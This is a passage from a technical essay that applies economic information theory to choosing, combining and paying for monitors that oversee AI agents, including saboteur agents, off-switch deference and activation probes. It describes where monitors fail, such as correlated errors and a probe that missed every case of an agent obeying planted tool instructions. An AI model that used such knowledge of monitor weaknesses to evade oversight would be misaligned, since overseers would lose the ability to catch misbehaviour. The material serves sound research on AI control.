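Kim's 1995 criterion can also compare channels when neither includes the other. It uses each observation's likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the agent deviates divided by its probability if the agent is honest. These ratios matter for the cost of pay because an efficient scheme pays less for observations that point to a deviation. Kim ranks one channel above another if its ratios are more spread out around the same mean. When the agent is honest, A's ratio is 50 in 1% of runs and about 0.51 in the rest, and C's is 4.5 in 20% of runs and 0.125 in the rest. Both average 1. But A has the highest ratio and C has the lowest, so Kim's criterion doesn't rank them either.

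Xia derives a family of rankings from the rewards the overseer can give. Channel *P* ranks above *Q* if the overseer can create with *P* every list of expected rewards, one for each state, that it can create with *Q*.

| Rewards the overseer can pay | What the ranking compares | Condition on the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Any, positive or negative | Which behavior the overseer can induce | *Q* = *PG* for some matrix *G* |
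| None below zero | Cost, if the agent is indifferent to risk | *Q* = *PG*, with no negative entries in *G* |
| None below zero or above a limit | Cost in all moral hazard problems Xia considers | Zonotope of *P* contains that of *Q* |
| (Blackwell's order) | Value in every decision problem | *Q* = *PG*, with no negative entries and rows that add up to 1 |

The condition in the top row is also Rosenthal's condition for an overseer that doesn't know the base rate. A and C are equivalent under this condition because the overseer can induce the same behavior with either, given large enough rewards and penalties.

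The second row matches Kim and Obara's weighted garbling. Their investigator, who examines a random tenth of runs and always reaches the right verdict, therefore ranks above both A and C. In the bonus example, the overseer pays 10 whenever the investigator clears a run and nothing otherwise. An honest agent gets 1 per run on average, which is less than with A or C. But if no bonus can exceed 5, an agent that cheats loses at most 0.5 on average, which is too little to deter it. The third row accounts for such limits.

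Blackwell's order requires more than any of these. An agent's incentives depend only on its expected reward in each state, so an overseer replacing *Q* with *P* has to match only one list of expected rewards at a time, and it can process *P* differently for each reward scheme. Under Blackwell's order, a single garbling of *P* has to reproduce all of *Q*'s observations at once, with probabilities that add up to 1.

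The earlier example with three AI agents, one of which is a saboteur, shows the difference. One channel identifies the saboteur 99% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. The other clears one of the two innocent agents at random. Suppose a manager has vouched for agent 1 and gets a reward of 1 if the second channel clears that agent. The manager's expected reward is 0 if agent 1 is the saboteur and 1/2 if it isn't. An overseer with the first channel can match this by giving a reward of about 0.505 when the channel identifies agent 2 or agent 3, and nothing otherwise. The same scheme works for managers who vouched for the other two agents.

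When the first channel reveals nothing, the overseer can pay all three managers nothing. But a garbling that reproduces the second channel would still have to clear an agent, because the second channel always does, and that agent may be the saboteur.

### When seeing more hurts the overseer

In all of these schemes, the overseer announces its rewards in advance and keeps to them. An overseer that decides afterwards what to do can be worse off with a more informative channel.

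Suppose an agent can do a task carefully, which reduces its payoff by 2, or hastily, which doesn't. It gets a reward of 3 if the overseer accepts the result. Careful work is worth 10 to the overseer. Hasty work is usable and worth 4 half of the time, and does damage of 10 the rest of the time. Rejected work is worth nothing to either side.

With a coarse monitor, the overseer sees only whether the agent was careful. Accepting hasty work would give the overseer −3 on average, so the overseer rejects it. The agent gets 1 for careful work and 0 for hasty work, so it works carefully, and the overseer gets 10.

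With a detailed monitor, the overseer also sees whether hasty work is usable. It accepts the usable half, since a payoff of 4 is better than nothing. Hasty work then gives the agent 1.5 on average, while careful work still gives it 1, so the agent works hastily. The overseer's payoff falls to 2, which is 8 less than with the coarse monitor, even though the detailed monitor dominates the coarse one.

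The overseer has to give up the detailed monitor in a way that the agent can rely on. If it secretly kept the monitor, it would still want to accept usable results, and an agent that expected this would be hasty. The overseer could also keep the detailed monitor and bind itself to reject all hasty work, which also yields 10. An overseer that can bind itself never loses from a better channel of this kind, because it can commit to ignoring the extra detail. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an overseer that interacts with AI agents over time. Better monitoring lets a committed overseer do more, but disclosing everything may not be the best way to use it.

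Google's policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can be read as a commitment to use less information in training. Dragan and Popa give the accidental penalty as an example of why Google has this policy. A developer who excludes the reasoning from grading loses a training signal but keeps the reasoning more informative for monitoring.

The detailed monitor did harm only because the two sides had some interests in common. Both preferred careful work that the overseer accepts to careless work that it rejects. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, better information can't hurt the player who receives it. Oversight of a determined saboteur might be such a game. The overseer can ignore the extra detail and still guarantee itself the payoff it could guarantee with the coarse monitor, and each side's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game is the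 most it can guarantee. According to *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025), Péski (2008) proved a counterpart of Blackwell's theorem for zero-sum games, which characterizes when one information structure is better than another for the player trying to maximize the payoff.

Lagziel and colleagues allow any mixture of shared and opposed interests. They compare "oracles", public sources of information that can vary how much they release to players who also have private information. One oracle dominates another if, in every game, it can produce every set of equilibrium outcomes that the other can. Unlike Péski's ranking, this one doesn't establish that any player is better off.

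In one example, two banks each decide whether to refinance today or tomorrow, and conditions are good on only one of the days. If both choose the good day, each earns $10 million. If only one does, it earns $25 million and the other loses $1 million. When Bank 1 knows which day is good and Bank 2 considers both equally likely, Bank 1 expects to earn $17.5 million and Bank 2 expects to earn $4.5 million. After a public announcement of the good day, each earns $10 million. Bank 1's expected profit falls by $7.5 million even though it already knew the good day, and the banks' joint expected profit falls by $2 million. A monitoring report is similarly public if both the overseer and the agent can read it, so its effect also depends on what the agent learns from it.

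The conditions for dominance between oracles depend on what the players already know. If oracles may randomize and the players' private information doesn't divide the states into groups that everyone can tell apart, one oracle dominates another exactly when it distinguishes every pair of states that the other does. With more than two such groups, Lagziel and colleagues have found only necessary conditions, and the full answer remains open.

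An AI system and a human can also have identical payoffs, the opposite extreme from a zero-sum game. Giving the human better information then can't lower the best payoff they can reach together, since they could always keep to their old plan. But it can make the AI system defer to the human less often. The following example is a small version of the Partially Observable Off-Switch Game, which Garber and colleagues introduced in 2024.

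A task is equally likely to be routine or unusual, and the AI system sees which it is. The human sees one of three equally likely reports. The AI system and the human can't tell each other what they have seen. The AI system can carry out an action immediately, drop it, or wait and let the human allow or stop it. The table gives the payoff to both if the action is carried out. The payoff is 0 if the action is dropped or stopped.

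| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unusual task | −5 | −3 | 5 |

Suppose the human can't tell reports 2 and 3 apart. In the best joint plan, the AI system always waits, and the human stops the action after report 1 and allows it otherwise. The average payoff is 1.

If the human can tell all three reports apart, the human does best to allow the action only after report 3, which prevents the losses from unusual tasks after report 2. But this policy would also stop many routine tasks that should go ahead. The AI system therefore does better to wait only on unusual tasks and carry out routine ones without waiting, which raises the average payoff on routine tasks from 0.67 to 1. The average payoff over all tasks rises to 1.33, although the AI system waits for the human half as often. An overseer who compared channels by how often the AI system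 waits for approval would therefore choose the worse one.

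## Choosing and combining channels when none is best for every decision

Monitors A and C remain incomparable even if an agent behaves the same under either one. If an overseer's range for the weighted cost ratio *r* includes 0.475, where the preferred monitor changes, the overseer can choose the monitor with the smaller worst-case regret or pay for both.

### Choosing one monitor for a range of cost ratios

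Suppose a developer must build either A or C before the overseer learns *r*, and expects *r* to be between 0.1 and 1. A monitor's regret is how much more the overseer loses with it than with the better of the two at that *r*. A's regret is largest at *r* = 1, where the scaled loss is 0.51 with A and 0.30 with C, a difference of 0.21. C's regret is largest at about *r* = 0.22, where C is useless and the loss is 0.222, compared with 0.121 with A, a difference of about 0.10. C has the smaller worst-case regret, so the developer should build C.

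That calculation holds the loss from a false alarm fixed, so it suits a developer who doesn't know how bad a miss is. A developer who knows only the loss from a miss has to divide each regret by *r*, which reverses the choice.

| What the developer doesn't know | Worst regret with A | Worst regret with C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a miss | 0.21 | 0.10 | C |
| Loss from a false alarm | 0.21 | 0.455 | A |

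C does badly when *r* is low. The amount of money at stake there is large if *r* is low because false alarms are very expensive, but small if *r* is low because misses are cheap.

The result also depends on where the range ends. If *r* could be at most 0.7, A would have the smaller worst regret in both rows. A developer who can assign probabilities to the values of *r* should compare average losses instead.

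The developer can avoid the problem by building both monitors and letting the overseer pick one once it knows how bad each kind of error would be. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) shows that such a choice is at least as good as another monitor in every decision problem if and only if some lottery over the available monitors dominates that other monitor. The lottery draws a monitor at random and reveals which one it drew and its output.

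Suppose a vendor offers monitor E, with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10.5%, halfway between A and C. Neither A nor C dominates E, because at that false-alarm rate A detects only 55% of misbehaving runs and C only 47%. But an overseer who tosses a coin to choose between A and C, then stops the runs that monitor flags, gets exactly E's rates. An overseer who can choose between A and C therefore never does better with E, whatever its decision problem. Wang's theorem also establishes the less obvious converse. If an overseer can do at least as well as with the vendor's monitor in every decision problem by choosing the best of its own monitors for that problem, then a single lottery over its monitors, with the same odds for every problem, dominates the vendor's monitor.

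### Running both monitors

If A's and C's errors are independent once the state is fixed, the overseer can multiply their probabilities.

| Who flags the run | Misbehaving | Benign | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.45 | 0.002 | 225 |
| Only A | 0.05 | 0.008 | 6.25 |
| Only C | 0.45 | 0.198 | 2.27 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.792 | 0.063 |

The best rule depends on *r*. Between 0.0044 and 0.16, the overseer should stop a run only if both monitors flag it. Between 0.16 and 0.44 it should follow A and ignore C, and between 0.44 and 15.8 it should stop a run that either monitor flags. The scaled losses are:

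| *r* | A alone | C alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0075 |
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| 0.3 | 0.160 | 0.230 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.258 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.708 |

Wang proves that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the most an overseer can lose by having to choose one monitor instead of running both equals the smallest deficiency that any lottery over the available monitors can achieve. For A and C, this is about 0.068. The worst case is an overseer who must use the same monitor for two decisions, one with *r* at 0.22, where A is better, and one with *r* at 1.98, where C is better.

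The overseer has to see both reports to get the full benefit. An alert that goes off whenever either monitor flags a run has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 20.8%. At *r* = 1 the overseer needs only this alert, but at *r* = 0.1 the alert is useless, because it doesn't distinguish two flags, which are strong evidence, from one, which is weak evidence. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about groups of language models in *Multi-agent decision making*, where they show that a vote or debate among the models is a garbling of their pooled information.

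Using both monitors need not mean checking every run twice. At *r* = 0.1 the overseer stops a run only if both monitors flag it, so it can use A first and then use C only on the runs A flags. With a 1% prior, that is 149 of every 10,000 runs. At *r* = 1 the overseer needs C's output on every run A doesn't flag, so using A first avoids very few checks.

### When the monitors make the same mistakes

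The gain shrinks if A and C tend to err on the same runs. Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, prove that for two yes-or-no monitors with fixed error rates, exactly one relationship between their outputs is worst, and every other relationship dominates it. For A and C, the worst case is that A flags only runs that C also flags. They also show that moving further from the worst case always helps, even past the point where the monitors are independent.

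| How the monitors' errors are related | Loss at *r* = 0.1 | Loss at *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A flags only runs that C flags | 0.0600 | 0.300 |
| Halfway between that and independence | 0.0585 | 0.279 |
| Independent | 0.0570 | 0.258 |
| A quarter further in the same direction | 0.0563 | 0.248 |

In the worst case, the second monitor does not help an overseer who can only stop or allow a run, even though the correlation between the flags is only 0.33 for misbehaving runs and 0.20 for benign ones. In the last row, A and C never flag the same benign run, so any run they both flag must be misbehaving. These monitors disagree more often than independent ones would, but their agreement is stronger evidence.

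An overseer who wrongly assumes that two monitors are independent can do worse than with no monitor. Suppose A flags only runs that C also flags, the prior is 1%, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. When both flag a run, the overseer multiplies their likelihood ratios and concludes that there is a 69% chance the run is misbehaving. The correct figure is 34%, because C's flag adds no information to A's. The overseer stops these runs and has a scaled loss of 0.015, compared with 0.010 if it had allowed every run. Zhang and colleagues' method for combining language models also multiplies probabilities, and they note that it becomes overconfident when the models' knowledge overlaps.

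An overseer may know each monitor's error rates but not how the errors are related. For this case, *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) looks for the rule with the best guaranteed payoff. With two states and two actions, that rule is to use only the best single source. At *r* = 1, this means following C, for a loss of 0.30 whatever the correlation. Stopping every run that either monitor flags has a loss between 0.20 and 0.31, depending on the correlation. Few overseers would want to forgo a possible 0.10 reduction in loss to avoid a possible 0.01 increase. Most would do better to run both monitors on the same labeled runs and count how often their errors coincide.

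With more than two actions, even the cautious rule can use several monitors. Suppose 30% of runs misbehave, as might happen in a test designed to provoke misbehavior. Stopping a benign run has a loss of 1, allowing a misbehaving run has a loss of 3, and reviewing a run has a loss of 0.2 in either state. The expected loss is 0.176 with A alone and 0.172 with C alone. If the overseer stops a run when both monitors flag it, reviews it when only one does, and allows it when neither does, the expected loss is at most 0.148, however the monitors' errors are related. A is better for deciding between stopping and reviewing, and C is better for deciding between reviewing and allowing. De Oliveira and colleagues show that, with two states, the cautious rule never needs as many monitors as there are actions.

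Tests of language-model monitors also suggest that diversity helps up to a point. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Koran et al., 2026) reports that 94.6% of diverse groups of five GPT-4.1-mini monitors beat a single GPT-4.1 call at about the same cost, but such groups didn't consistently beat the much stronger GPT-5.1.

### The smallest upgrade on two monitors

Instead of running A and C together, a developer might look for the least informative monitor that dominates both. With two states, such a monitor always exists. Bertschinger and Rauh construct it from the smallest convex region that contains both channels' attainable error rates. For A and C, the upper edge of that region has corners at A's rates and at C's rates, so the resulting monitor has three ratings.

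| State | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Benign | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

An overseer who treats only "high" as a flag has monitor A, and one who treats both "high" and "medium" as flags has monitor C. The table also describes the combined reports of A and C when A flags only runs that C flags. This case is the worst because any pair of reports from A and C dominates each monitor, and so also dominates the smallest upgrade.

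With three or more states, a smallest upgrade may not exist. Suppose the states are honest work, sabotage and cheating, and a developer has one monitor for each. Each monitor flags its own state with probability 5/6 and each of the other two with probability 1/3. The developer wants to replace all three with a single monitor and could use either U or V, both from Bertschinger and Rauh's proof.

| State | U: 1 | U: 2 | U: 3 | V: 1 | V: 2 | V: 3 |
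|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Sabotage | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Cheating | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Both U and V dominate all three specialized monitors. For example, an overseer with U can imitate the monitor for honest work by flagging every run with observation 2, half of those with observation 1, and none of those with observation 3.

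The three monitors have no smallest upgrade. If they had one, U and V would each have to dominate it. Its zonotope, the set of flag rates an overseer can achieve with it in the three states, would then have to be exactly the region that U's and V's zonotopes share. That region has triangular faces. Every face of a zonotope is itself a zonotope and so looks the same after a half turn. A triangle does not, so no channel has this region as its zonotope.

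Some pairs of channels must also lack a smallest upgrade. If every pair had one, the developer could find one for all three monitors by taking the smallest upgrade of two of them, then the smallest upgrade of that result and the third monitor. Neither U nor V is at least as good as the other for every decision, so the developer still has to consider which decisions the replacement is for.

### Complements and substitutes

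At *r* = 0.01, neither A nor C reduces the overseer's loss alone, but together they reduce it by a quarter. At *r* = 0.3, C is useful alone but adds nothing to A. *When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) calls two channels complements if having either one makes the other more valuable in every decision problem, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable in every decision problem. A and C are neither, because each makes the other more valuable at *r* = 0.01 and less valuable at *r* = 0.3.

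Börgers and colleagues determine whether two channels are complements or substitutes through a Blackwell comparison between two artificial channels. One gives the overseer both reports or nothing, depending on a coin toss. The other gives the overseer one of the two reports, chosen by a coin toss. The original channels are complements if the both-or-nothing channel dominates, and substitutes if the one-or-the-other channel dominates. With A and C, the likelihood ratio can reach 225 in the both-or-nothing channel but only 50 in the other, so A and C can't be substitutes. The same argument applies to any two informative monitors with independent errors, as long as neither reveals the state with certainty.

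Two channels that are uninformative separately can reveal the state with certainty when combined, like the coin toss and the encrypted message in the one-time pad example. Suppose that a user asks an agent to delete a folder in half of all runs and to keep it in the other half. A benign agent does what the user asked, and a misbehaving agent does the opposite. The instruction log and the action log each contain "delete" half the time, whether the agent is benign or misbehaving, but an overseer who compares the logs can tell with certainty which it is. Cheng and Börgers give a similar example, in which two experts always agree in one state and always disagree in the other.

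A developer who tested each log alone and dropped those that scored no better than chance would therefore drop both. It could instead measure how much performance falls when it removes one channel from the full set, but this test can mislead when channels are substitutes. With two identical copies of A, removing either one doesn't reduce performance, so the developer could wrongly conclude that it needs neither. After dropping a channel, the developer should repeat the test before dropping another.

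### When a dominated channel is the right purchase

The analysis so far has treated both monitors as free. Liang distinguishes Blackwell's ranking by usefulness from measures of how difficult information is to produce or process, and an overseer choosing which monitors to buy needs both. Using A and C together dominates using A alone, but C adds nothing when *r* is between 0.16 and 0.44, so it isn't worth buying at any price in that range. At *r* = 1 with a 1% prior, C is worth adding if it costs less than about a quarter of the loss from stopping one benign run.

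*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) subtracts a monitor's drawbacks, including memory use, computing delay and reviewers' time, from the benefit of its alarms. False alarms also become more likely with repeated checks. If a monitor checks ten steps of a benign run and its errors are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per step means a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm. At 20% per step, the chance is 89%. A monitor with C's error rate would soon overwhelm a reviewer who has to respond to every alarm.

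An activation probe is a common example of a channel that takes fewer resources to use than the full visible record but is dominated by it for an ideal overseer with the model's weights. But, as Gao notes, a probe can reuse computation the agent's model has already done and return a score before the agent completes a harmful action. Suppose a reviewer compares A's and C's reports after each run, while A used alone can stop a run immediately. At *r* = 1, using A alone is better if fewer than about 73% of the reviewer's detections come in time.

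However, a low price doesn't make a probe worth having. In one of Gao's tests, a probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. At the threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out.

Cheaper data can also make up for lost detail. Suppose an overseer collects many independent flags about the same state from a random mix of A and C, but a cheap version of the service leaves out which monitor produced each flag. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, show that unlabeled flags are equivalent to flags from a single monitor with the average rates, which here are monitor E's. Labeled flags dominate unlabeled ones, since an overseer can ignore the labels. But the advantage has a limit that depends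 only on the average true-negative rate *x* and the average detection rate *y*:

$$\frac{\ln(2 - x - y)}{\ln\!\big(\sqrt{x(1-y)} + \sqrt{y(1-x)}\big)}$$

For E the limit is about 3.8, so the labeled flags no longer dominate the unlabeled ones when an overseer has more than 3.8 unlabeled flags for each labeled one. The unlabeled flags don't necessarily dominate beyond that limit, although Immorlica and colleagues conclude that they do. If a few of the sources reveal the state with certainty, labeled flags sometimes prove misbehavior, which no number of unlabeled flags can do.

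An overseer with one fixed decision needs much less extra data. Based on the Chernoff information, about 1.3 unlabeled flags from A and C replace one labeled flag in large samples. The unlabeled service is therefore the better purchase for this overseer if each flag costs less than about 78% of the price of a labeled one.

Privacy can be a reason to choose a dominated channel even when the better one is free. Suppose the full log of an agent's work includes a customer's medical records. The log dominates any flag made from it, for any list of states, so it is also at least as useful to a thief who wants to learn about the customer's health. A developer could run the monitor on the customer's servers and receive only the flags, but then it could not investigate flagged runs itself unless the customer released those logs.
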